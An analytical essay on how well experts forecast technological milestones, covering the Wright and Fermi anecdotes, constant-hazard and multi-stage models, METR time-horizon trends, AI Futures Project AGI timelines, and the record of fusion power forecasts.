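Yudkowsky thought that people would always be able to explain away any striking achievement that might warn them AGI was near. Machines first master the tasks whose difficulty people have most overestimated, so each success partly shows that the task was easier than it seemed. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers learned more about chess than about the distance to AGI. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat top players of the board game Go, impressed Yudkowsky more because its methods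 were more general. But he did not know whether a win at Go came ten years before AGI, and he thought nobody else knew either.

The fire alarm in the title comes from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without looking foolish. Yudkowsky predicted that nothing short of a working AGI would serve as such an alarm for AI.

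The essay therefore claims that hardly anyone can date a breakthrough more than a year or two ahead, and that people will not agree that AGI is close, whatever the evidence. The second claim could be true even if the first is false, since people can dispute a good warning as easily as a bad one. The historical cases mainly support the first claim.

### What Wright, Fermi and Rutherford said

Toby Ord used the cases of Wright, Fermi and the physicist Ernest Rutherford in his book *The Precipice*. All three cases are less clear than short accounts of them suggest.

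The evidence for Wright's remark is a 1908 speech to the Aéro-Club de France, in which he recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. That summer the brothers had tested a glider that produced about a third of the lift they had calculated, and they left the test site doubting that they would continue. Time magazine gives the remark as "a thousand years". The two versions differ by a factor of twenty, so Wright was probably expressing discouragement rather than estimating a date.

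In the version printed in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright*, Wright adds that he had avoided all predictions ever since, which was untrue. In a letter dated 1 January 1908, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, Wright (1908) told Chanute, an engineer and friend, that he still held to his prediction that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem of flight independently. He based this forecast on how little the French machines of 1907 had improved on one from 1906. He also mocked three aviation pioneers who had predicted two years earlier that someone in France would surpass the Wrights within three months.

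Twelve days after that letter, the French aviator Henri Farman won a prize for the first circular flight of more than a kilometre, according to Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation*. The three-month forecast was clearly too early. Wright's was arguably too late, but that depends on whether Farman had "solved" flight and on when the five years began, a date the letter doesn't include. Errors in both directions are to be expected if the short-notice view is right, but these are only a few forecasts about one invention.

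Newspapers were more dismissive than the inventors. The Washington Post declared in 1897 that "It is a fact that man can't fly", according to the FAA's *A Legacy of Greatness*. Yet there were public signs of progress around that time. Samuel Langley of the Smithsonian Institution had flown a large steam-driven model in 1896, and in 1899 the US government gave him $25,000 to build a full-sized machine, according to the National Park Service's *What Dreams We Have*.

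In Ord's account, Fermi told the physicist Leo Szilard in 1939 that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility". When someone asked what he meant, he said ten percent. Isidor Rabi, another physicist in the room, objected that ten percent is not remote if it means we may die of it. Fermi was estimating the probability that a chain reaction was possible at all, and gave no date. Yudkowsky recalled Fermi saying a year later that nuclear power was fifty years off, which would have been a dated forecast, but Yudkowsky admitted he had lost the citation.

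In a 1933 speech, Rutherford, then the leading authority on the atom, called the idea of harnessing atomic energy "moonshine". In Ord's telling, Szilard thought of the chain reaction the next morning. Ord adds in a footnote that Rutherford's confidence had annoyed Szilard and set him looking for a way to prove him wrong, and that historians dispute both when he had the idea and how much of the problem it solved. Rutherford may also have been hiding what he saw as a possible weapon. Rutherford gave no date, and Szilard had only an idea, not a reactor. The first chain reaction came nine years after the speech.

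### Aird's reply and the rejoinders

In *Failures in technology forecasting?*, Aird (2020) agreed with much of what Ord and Yudkowsky concluded but thought these cases gave their conclusions little support. Wright made his remark once, in private, during years of work on flight. Even if he meant it, it is weak evidence about how far to trust experts' public forecasts. Fermi's ten percent may not have been a mistake, since events that a well-calibrated person gives a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. We would need the rest of his forecasts to tell whether he was well calibrated.

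Yudkowsky noted that most of the world learned of the atomic bomb from the headlines about Hiroshima, but governments had worked hard to keep it secret. Harry Truman did not hear of the American project until he became president. Aird argued that the bomb is therefore a poor guide to a field that publishes much of its research, as AI did in 2020. One reader replied that the comparison depends on how open AI research is during the final advances, when it might be much less open.

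Aird's most important objection is that the four examples came from people who were looking for failed forecasts. They could have found four whether experts are right 99% or 1% of the time, so the examples are very weak evidence of how often experts are right. Ord, Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stuart Russell also drew on the same few stories. They may have taken them from each other, but Aird suggested that clearer failures might be hard to find.

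Commenters disputed several of these points. One argued that an expert's well-calibrated 10% doesn't help listeners if the expert calls the chance "remote", because they will take that to mean close to zero. Aird replied that listeners can easily fix this by asking for a number, as someone did with Fermi. The first commenter also argued that Fermi's exact figure mattered less than how little he could know in 1939. Another thought that the Rutherford story supported Ord and Yudkowsky, because a denial that provokes someone to disprove it shows how unpredictable technology is.

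The best reply to the objection about selection was that even hand-picked cases are informative if they come from a small enough set. If history contains about a hundred technologies as important as flight and nuclear energy, and those two surprised nearly everyone, then at least 2% of such technologies did. That is enough to worry anyone planning for AGI, but a minimum of 2% is far too low to support Yudkowsky's claim that this happens "very often".

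People predicted other milestones correctly years ahead. In 1964, they thought a Moon landing was a few years away, and the first came in 1969. Those who followed computer chess correctly expected machines to overtake humans before the end of the century. These cases are as hand-picked as the Wright and Fermi examples, but they show that major achievements don't always look distant until they arrive.

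How much we learn from an expert's forecast that a technology is decades away depends on how often experts say this when the technology is actually near. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a technology is less than five years away, and an expert says it is decades away. If experts say this in 90% of the cases where it is true and in 60% of the cases where the technology is near, the chance of a near arrival falls only to about 7%. If they say it in just 5% of the near cases, the chance falls to 0.6%. Yudkowsky's argument holds only if the rate is something like 60%. The Wright and Fermi anecdotes show that the rate is above zero, but estimating it would require a sample of forecasts chosen without regard to how they turned out.

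### A constant chance of arrival

Forecasts can stay uninformative about timing even when the forecaster makes no mistakes. Suppose a milestone has the same chance of arriving every year, however long people have waited, and a 50% chance of arriving within 25 years. The chance that it has not arrived after t years is 2^(−t/25). If it has not yet arrived, the chance that it arrives in the next year is always 1 − 2^(−1/25), or about 2.7%.

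Suppose s years pass without the milestone arriving. The chance of waiting at least t more years is then 2^(−(s+t)/25) divided by 2^(−s/25), which is 2^(−t/25), so the time already spent waiting makes no difference. A forecaster who knows the exact chance will always give a median wait of 25 years, even on the day the milestone arrives. Her 80% range will stay at about 4 to 83 years ahead, and her probability of arrival within ten years will stay at 24%.

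She is perfectly calibrated. Out of 1,000 separate milestones of this kind, about 242 will arrive in the first ten years, which is the 24% she predicted. Of the 758 that remain, about 24% will arrive in the next ten. Her forecasts are also useful for comparing milestones, since she can tell one with a 25-year half-life from one with a 250-year half-life. But she can't tell the year before an arrival from any other year, so her forecasts never become clearer.

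About 54 of these 1,000 milestones would produce stories like Wright's, arriving within two years after she first forecast 25 years. A historian who wrote only about those 54 would conclude that she was a hopeless forecaster. If Wright's "fifty years" had been a sound median of this kind, flight would still have had a 2.7% chance of arriving within two years. That is unlikely for any one inventor, but if enough inventors make forecasts, it is bound to happen to someone.

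The model fits best when a technology is missing a single insight, nobody can tell how close anyone is to finding it, and the technology follows soon after the discovery. Some famous open problems in mathematics seem to be like this, and mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve them.

Flight and nuclear energy fit less well. According to the National Park Service, earlier experimenters had laid the groundwork for wings and engines by 1899, and the main thing missing was control, especially of roll. Wilbur Wright found a workable solution that July, four years before he flew. Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction nine years before the first one. In both cases, someone who knew of the insight and understood its importance could have forecast better than by assuming a constant 2.7% chance each year. But the Wright case also supports Yudkowsky, because Wilbur lost hope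 in 1901 even though he already had the insight.

The model also fails when a project has visible stages, as the Moon programme did, or when the effort behind it changes. If doubling the number of researchers doubles the yearly chance, the half-life falls from 25 years to 12.5, and forecasters can detect the change by counting researchers. AI forecasts have also changed, which would not have happened if forecasters believed in a constant chance. A graph in Ord's essay for Forethought shows that the average Metaculus forecast of the time until AGI fell from about fifty years to about five over a five-year period.

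A forecaster who doesn't know the yearly chance will also change her forecast as time passes, and her expected wait may get longer. Suppose she thinks the half-life is equally likely to be 10 years or 100 years. Her median wait is then 26 years. If 50 years pass without an arrival, she should be about 96% sure that the half-life is 100 years, and her median wait will be 94 years. It will have grown by 68 years in 50 years, even though she reasoned correctly throughout.

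### Acting without knowing the date

Ord reaches a similar view to Yudkowsky's without relying on the old anecdotes. In the Forethought essay, he argues that informed people disagree too much about AI for anyone to be confident in a narrow range. Anyone who was would be assuming that they see more clearly than equally capable people, many of whom have evidence from other fields. Most experts who publish full probability distributions also give very wide ones.

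Ord also says that the uncertainty is "very unlikely to be resolved until the events are upon us". He gives less support for this claim, but Yudkowsky argued that after each breakthrough, researchers still won't know how many more they need, so they will be about as uncertain as before.

Expert opinion in 2026 has been unsettled enough to fit this view. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls making a video about why many AI experts had come to expect AGI later than they had a year before. By the time he published it, opinion was already moving back toward earlier dates. This shows that a year of new evidence did not settle the question, though a later year's evidence still might.

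Ord is mainly interested in what people should do if the uncertainty lasts. He warns officials against picking whichever plausible date suits them. If a mayor hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, it probably won't erupt, but the mayor can't plan only for that. One common mistake, according to the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, is to treat "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual.

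Ord thinks waiting for a clearer date is no better, because only rushed and crude responses will be left by then. The constant-chance model shows how much waiting can lower the chance of being ready. Suppose preparations take ten years and the milestone has a half-life of 25 years. Starting now gives a 76% chance of finishing in time, while planning to start in ten years gives a 57% chance. Someone who delays because the milestone is "25 years away" will have the same reason to delay next year, and so may never start.

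Ord recommends hedging against early arrival by giving it more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. He thinks governments and universities hedge too little. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may hedge too much, and so neglect projects that take years to produce results, such as founding a research field or training students.

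Ord gives the example of writing a book, which takes about five years to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a new book keeps about 80% of the value it would have if there were no risk of its coming too late. More generally, he guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it would still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI. If transformative AI arrives late, he expects the world to be very different by then, perhaps with other leading companies and governments, so plans that depend on today's arrangements would be worth less.

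In a reply to the Forethought essay, one reader accepted the wide range of dates but argued that most people should still plan for an early arrival. The reader thought it was easier to plan for a world that resembles the present one, and expected work done for an early arrival to be more useful if AI came late than work done for a late arrival would be if AI came early. Another reader doubted that people working on AI risk were hedging enough even now, arguing that they put too much effort into making AI safe and too little into gaining more time.

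## The view that measured trends show arrival coming

On the trend view, engineers usually build many inferior versions of a technology before one succeeds, and measurements of those versions show how much improvement is still needed. The forecaster in the constant-chance model learned nothing while she waited because she could see no progress between the first attempt and success.

### Chess and Go

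Chess suits this approach unusually well because players and programs have ratings based on their results. A player rated d points above an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the points, which is 76% for a 200-point lead. Players with equal ratings should each score half. Forecasters therefore knew that a computer had to reach roughly the rating of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, which was about 2,800.

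In his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by about 1998. He later explained that computers had been gaining about 45 rating points a year while the best humans stayed roughly level. In 1983 Belle had become the first computer to reach master strength, with a rating of about 2,250. At 45 points a year, its successors would take about twelve years to gain the 550 points they still needed to match the champion, which gives 1995. Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the champion, in May 1997.

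Forecasters without a trend to follow did worse. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which was 29 years too early. But having a trend didn't guarantee an accurate date. The engineers who built Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, had plotted how ratings rose as machines searched more positions per second. They wrote in *Scientific American* in 1990 that their machine might beat the world champion as early as 1992. Their trend linked ratings to search speed, so getting a date from it also required predicting when a fast enough machine would exist.

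Extrapolating the trend in Go gave a date about eight years too late. Nick Bostrom noted in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that Go programs had been improving by about one dan, or grade, a year, and that at this rate they might beat the world champion in about a decade. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best programs, also guessed ten years in 2014. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in March 2016, only about two years after these forecasts.

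AlphaGo used neural networks to choose moves and judge positions, and it ran on far more hardware than earlier programs. DeepMind reported that it won 494 of 495 games against rival programs, so it had broken sharply from the earlier trend. There had been some warning in December 2014, when researchers published a neural network that predicted experts' moves 55% of the time, but people had to look beyond Go programs' grades to see its significance.

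Chess ratings rose steadily because faster hardware kept improving the same basic method, while in Go the method changed. Forecasters could not have predicted from the ratings alone whether the method would change, and this is the main weakness of the trend view.

### Why the range narrows

Suppose a milestone requires five stages in sequence, each taking five years on average. If each stage has a constant chance of ending at any moment, the standard deviation of its length is also five years. The variances add, so the expected wait is 25 years with a standard deviation of √5 × 5, or about 11 years. A single stage of the same kind averaging 25 years would have a standard deviation of 25 years.

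| Stages left | Expected wait | Standard deviation | Deviation as share of wait | Chance of arrival within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 years | 11.2 years | 45% | 0.006% |
| 3 | 15 years | 8.7 years | 58% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 10 years | 7.1 years | 71% | 6% |
| 1 | 5 years | 5 years | 100% | 33% |

As arrival gets closer, the forecasts' 80% range narrows in years but widens relative to the time left. At the start, it runs from about 12 to 40 years ahead, so the upper end is about three times the lower end. With one stage left, it runs from six months to eleven and a half years, and the upper end is 22 times the lower end.

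As stages are completed, the chance of arrival within two years rises from almost zero to one in three, so counting them gives some warning. But the final stage has a constant chance of ending each year, so forecasts stop improving once it begins.

All of this assumes that the forecaster knows how many stages there are, which Yudkowsky doubted. If she can't tell whether one stage remains or three, her expected wait could be 5 years or 15.

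### METR time horizons

For AI, the best-known trend is in the time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a system completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It then runs each AI system six times on every task and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

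A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and AI systems usually finish them much faster. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, so they resemble work given to a new contractor more than work done by someone who knows the project. A system with a two-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do every piece of office work that takes a person two hours.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the horizons of models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date.

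With exponential growth, the time until a milestone is d × log₂(L/x), where d is the doubling time, x is the current horizon and L is the horizon the milestone requires. An error in d shifts the forecast less as x approaches L, but an error in L shifts it by the same number of doublings however close x is. If the milestone requires eight times the horizon the forecaster assumes, it will arrive three doublings later than she expects, whether she makes the forecast ten years ahead or one.

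### How the AI Futures Project gets its dates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, has made the most detailed forecasts from these trends. Its main milestone until late 2026 was the Automated Coder, an AI system so good that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The group first used METR time horizons. Each forecaster estimates the current doubling time, the horizon an Automated Coder needs, and whether doublings will speed up. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) changed two of these estimates. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland lowered their median doubling times from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 respectively, partly because new models had continued the faster trend. Kokotajlo also cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one, because Claude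 Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, this change alone brings arrival forward by about six months.

The assumption about whether doublings speed up can matter even more. If ten doublings remain and each takes four months, they take 40 months in total. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the ten take 26 months, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months.

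The full model converts the required horizon into effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. If a company doubles its computing power and halves the computation needed for the same performance, effective compute rises fourfold. The model then simulates how fast effective compute will grow, allowing for changes in investment and for AI speeding up AI research.

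In August 2026 the group added two other ways to set the requirement. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They assumed that uplift minus one, the gain over working without AI, grows roughly exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would mean an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. The table shows how this result changes when one estimate changes.

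| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of the gain | Uplift required | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |

The group discusses all these alternative values. The required uplift matters little, but the current uplift matters a great deal, and nobody has measured it well. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic found an average of 4, but employees may overestimate their own speed-up.

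The other new method uses revenue. The leading AI company's annualised revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. The forecasters guess how much such a company would earn when it first had an Automated Coder, then extrapolate revenue to estimate when it would reach that level. They expected revenue to grow five- to sevenfold a year, so a guess that is ten times too low makes the date 14 to 17 months too early.

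Each forecaster weights the three methods and adjusts the combined result. Brendan Halstead, for example, cut the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%, because the model's forecast seemed overconfident. The forecasts also assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible, so a delay caused by a government-imposed pause would not count as an error.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the inputs to all three, and the group acknowledged that its existing views might have influenced such choices. The methods also all assume that recent progress will continue, so a slowdown would make all three dates too early.

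Progress had sped up more than the model had forecast. In November 2026, METR published an 11-week study of Anthropic, which estimated that the company's models had been improving since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's findings to mean that AI itself was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

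The group then estimated when an AI system would replace all of a company's human researchers, a harder milestone than the Automated Coder. It got mid-2028 by extrapolating employees' reports of their own speed-up, and late 2027 by extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI had automated. When it kept only the model runs that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median was February 2027. The dates differ by well over a year, although the earliest was three months away.

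Outsiders can't check the figure that moved these forecasts. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which it considered proprietary.

### What level counts as arrival

Critics of these forecasts argue that METR time horizons can't be used to predict when AGI will arrive, because nobody knows what horizon AGI requires. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* made this argument soon after METR published the first version of its graph. It held that the study showed little about AGI except that the most aggressive forecasts were probably wrong. Lifland and his co-authors largely accepted the point in August 2026, when they wrote that possibly no finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, which was one of their reasons for turning to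 uplift.

The next table starts from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February 2026. It uses two doubling times from METR (2026), which are 89 days for models since 2024 and about 196 days for the full series since 2019.

| Required 50% horizon | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | January 2027 | February 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | November 2027 | January 2030 |
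| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | September 2028 | November 2031 |

Under exponential growth, large disagreements about the required level change the forecast date fairly little. Raising the requirement from a month to ten years, a factor of 120, delays the date by 20 months at the faster pace and by less than four years at the slower one. A trend forecaster can therefore be very unsure of the level and still rule out a wait of several decades, if the trend continues and the milestone can be measured on this scale at all.

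The second condition is doubtful, because real work is messier than METR's tests. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks rarely punish mistakes or involve other people, and that METR's human times come from a small, biased sample. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs and that AI systems do worse on messy tasks. It replies that other domains show similar exponential trends, though at higher or lower horizons. If the horizon for real work is always one thirtieth of METR's figure, arrival comes about five doublings later, or 20 months if each doubling takes four months.

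In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that the gap is growing. He cites records of internal AI use at OpenAI and Google, in which the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time has risen much more slowly than the METR trend implies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that take four to eight.

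Fitting METR's kind of curve to those four figures gives a rough trend. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 15 minutes, doubling every five months, which is close to the pace AI Futures assumes. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Both 80% values lie far outside the task lengths OpenAI reported, so they could easily be wrong. But they suggest that Naam and his opponents may both be right, because AI is getting better at long tasks faster than it is becoming reliable at short ones. Companies may need that reliability before they can do without human engineers.

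### Which trend to extrapolate

The two doubling times in the table come from the same data. The longer series includes more models, and the shorter one describes how companies build AI now. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January figures, predicts that the fast pace will be temporary. It attributes the pace to reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, and argues that growth will slow once this training takes up a sizeable share of spending on computation.

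Forecasts that relied mainly on the slower trend soon looked too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes her January forecast of the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but she set her median at 24 hours in case growth had sped up, and her 20th percentile at 15. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and by early March she considered her forecast much too conservative.

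Statistical checks support the doubling time more than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At four months per doubling, that would shift an arrival date by about five months.

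However, multiplying task length by the same factor does not always increase difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This probably accounts for part of the rapid rise in time horizons between GPT-4 and o1. The continued rise since then is harder to attribute to this effect, because it took place at task lengths where difficulty increases steadily with length.

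The acceleration may also be limited to certain kinds of work. Epoch AI, a research institute, found it mainly in programming and mathematics, where companies can train models more easily because computers can check the answers.

### Measuring near the top of the scale

METR's test became less precise as AI improved, even though a trend should be most useful when the milestone is near. METR needs tasks that a system fails in order to locate the system's limit, and it had few very long tasks. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours, which is 3.6 doublings, or almost a year of progress even at the fastest pace. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

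METR responded by writing harder tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the new tests include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse where success required judgement. When METR asked the models to design new AI tests, its staff found none of the designs useful.

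In a 2025 pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, eight AI forecasting specialists gave a median 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029, and ten superforecasters gave a median of 8%. Both groups thought they would learn little from AI beating people on an existing set of day-long research tasks, since many already expected that by 2027. But if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median would rise to 18%, while the specialists' would rise only to 20.5%.

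## The view that expert dates keep receding, and the record of fusion power

Few technologies have a measured trend like the one for chess ratings, so experts base most of their predicted dates on judgement. People who believe these dates keep receding think this judgement reflects the experts' own situation more than the state of the technology.

People tend to enter a field because they expect it to succeed, and those who lose hope tend to leave. Those who stay need money from governments or investors, who seldom pay for results a century away. A very near date is also risky, because colleagues will remember it. A date about twenty years away avoids both problems. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) describes this explanation, in which forecasters get credit for working on something relevant and nobody can prove them wrong during their current career.

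Experience does little to correct the habit. Armstrong and Sotala cite psychological research showing that experts judge best when they face similar cases repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. Weather forecasters get this feedback every day, but a physicist who predicts the date of the first fusion power plant may retire before learning whether the prediction was right.

An expert forecast of "twenty years" should not change anyone's estimate if experts would give it whether the milestone was ten years away or sixty. Turchi, the plasma physicist who complained that the predicted number of years to fusion kept growing, thinks this problem is worst while a technology is still exploratory, when optimism can count for more than facts. But a long run of wrong dates doesn't show that a technology will never arrive. Turchi notes that people once joked that electric rocket propulsion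 was always thirty years away, and hundreds of spacecraft now use it.

### Ninety-five predictions about AI

Armstrong and Sotala tested these ideas on predictions of human-level AI. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI.

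Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He used the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, the year by which the forecaster saw a 50% chance of AI if one was given, and the median if several experts had answered together. If a forecaster gave a date only for a weaker or stronger kind of AI, Armstrong used that date unchanged.

Of the 62 predictions that the study classed as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The lead times of the 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past failures. They found no support for another popular theory, that forecasters expect AI just in time to save their own lives. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's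 expected death.

The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, reported that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column in their spreadsheet, and both agreed. The column recorded how each person had reached a prediction. The 62 "expert" entries were those based on unexplained expert judgement, sometimes another person's. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups. Armstrong then counted the predictions again by the forecaster's field.

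| Forecasters | AI 10 to 25 years away | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Of the groups, the people trying to build AGI were the most likely to expect it within 10 to 25 years. Hope may have affected their dates, but people who already think AGI is near are also more likely to work on it. The samples are also small. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, an edited version of the data, has only six futurists and six "others" who made predictions after 1999.

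The comparison with past failures still stands, but it shows only that recent forecasters gave about the same lead times as earlier ones. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so every prediction of an earlier date had failed, whatever the reasoning behind it. The similar lead times do fit the view that expert dates keep receding.

AI Impacts cut the 95 predictions to 65 by removing duplicates, survey results entered as single predictions, and some entries collected in a biased way. Among the 65, the correlation between the year of a prediction and its lead time was 0.13. It would have been strongly negative if forecasters had kept predicting the same date. However, most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, which is a short period for detecting a trend.

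All six predictions from before 1980 put AI less than 30 years away, the median for predictions overall. But AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reports that a larger survey from that period was not unusually optimistic. The early optimists may have been the ones who spoke in public. Surveys of AI researchers and others have generally given dates about a decade later than public statements by similar people. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* estimates that such biases make public predictions less than ten years too early. This supports the idea that people publicise exciting dates, but the effect is much too small to explain errors of fifty years.

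The median date in the 2012 study was 2030, 18 years away. If forecasters had kept the same lead time, their median in 2026 would be about 2044. But central estimates from prediction markets and models based on computing power are now in the 2030s, according to Sarma and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the forecasters and definitions differ, but the predicted date appears to have moved by much less than the 14 years that have passed.

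### Fusion dates that have come due

Fusion has a longer record than AGI and a clearer test of arrival. Homi Bhabha gave his twenty-year forecast for fusion power in 1955. The same week, John Cockcroft, who directed Britain's atomic research centre at Harwell, told reporters that he thought nobody could forecast when it would come, according to the newspaper report *Harnessing H-Power*.

By 1958, when his centre had just announced results from a fusion machine called ZETA, Cockcroft was willing to guess when fusion would provide useful power. Time reported his view that it could not possibly take less than ten years and might take fifty. "Twenty plus is about the most reasonable guess," he said. He was also 90% certain that ZETA had produced some fusion, a claim he had to withdraw within months.

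Ten years later, the physicist David Rose told Science News that full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might need another 20 to 30 years to reach the grid. Temming reprints the forecast in *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy*. Even the slowest version of this schedule would have put fusion on the grid by 2003.

The table adds two American government targets and four statements that Takeda and colleagues collected for their study of how many years away people said fusion power was. A demonstration plant is the first to send fusion power to the grid, and a commercial plant is one that companies would build for profit.

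| Year | Forecast | Date given | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Bhabha, useful electricity | 1975 | At least 51 years too early |
| 1958 | Cockcroft, useful power | About 1978, perhaps 2008 | At least 48 years too early, or 18 from the latest date |
| 1968 | Rose, power on the grid | 1993 to 2003 | At least 23 years too early |
| 1980 | Congress, demonstration plant | 2000 | At least 26 years too early |
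| 1986 | Commercial plant "25 or 30 years away" | 2011 or 2016 | At least 10 years too early |
| 1989 | Fusion energy "10 or 20 years away" | 1999 or 2009 | At least 17 years too early |
| 1989 | Large-scale commercial use | Not before 2015, probably 2030 or later | Correct so far |
| 1990 | Government panel, demonstration plant | 2025 | At least 1 year too early |
| 2000 | Demonstration plant "at least 25 years away" | 2025 or later | Correct |

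Takeda and colleagues list the 2025 target under 2005, but an advisory panel had recommended it in 1990. Takeda's team took it from Dean's *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (2004), which describes the panel's recommendation.

Cockcroft's doubts improved his score. If his ten to fifty years was an 80% range, his interval score is at least 22 (lower is better), with 4 for the range's width and at least 18 for the miss. A forecast of 1978 alone would have scored at least 48.

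Fusion power has not arrived, so every forecast that it would be here by now had to be wrong, and the seven failures don't count as seven separate pieces of evidence. The two successful forecasts gave only a lower limit on the arrival date, and a forecast of that kind can't be proved wrong until fusion arrives.

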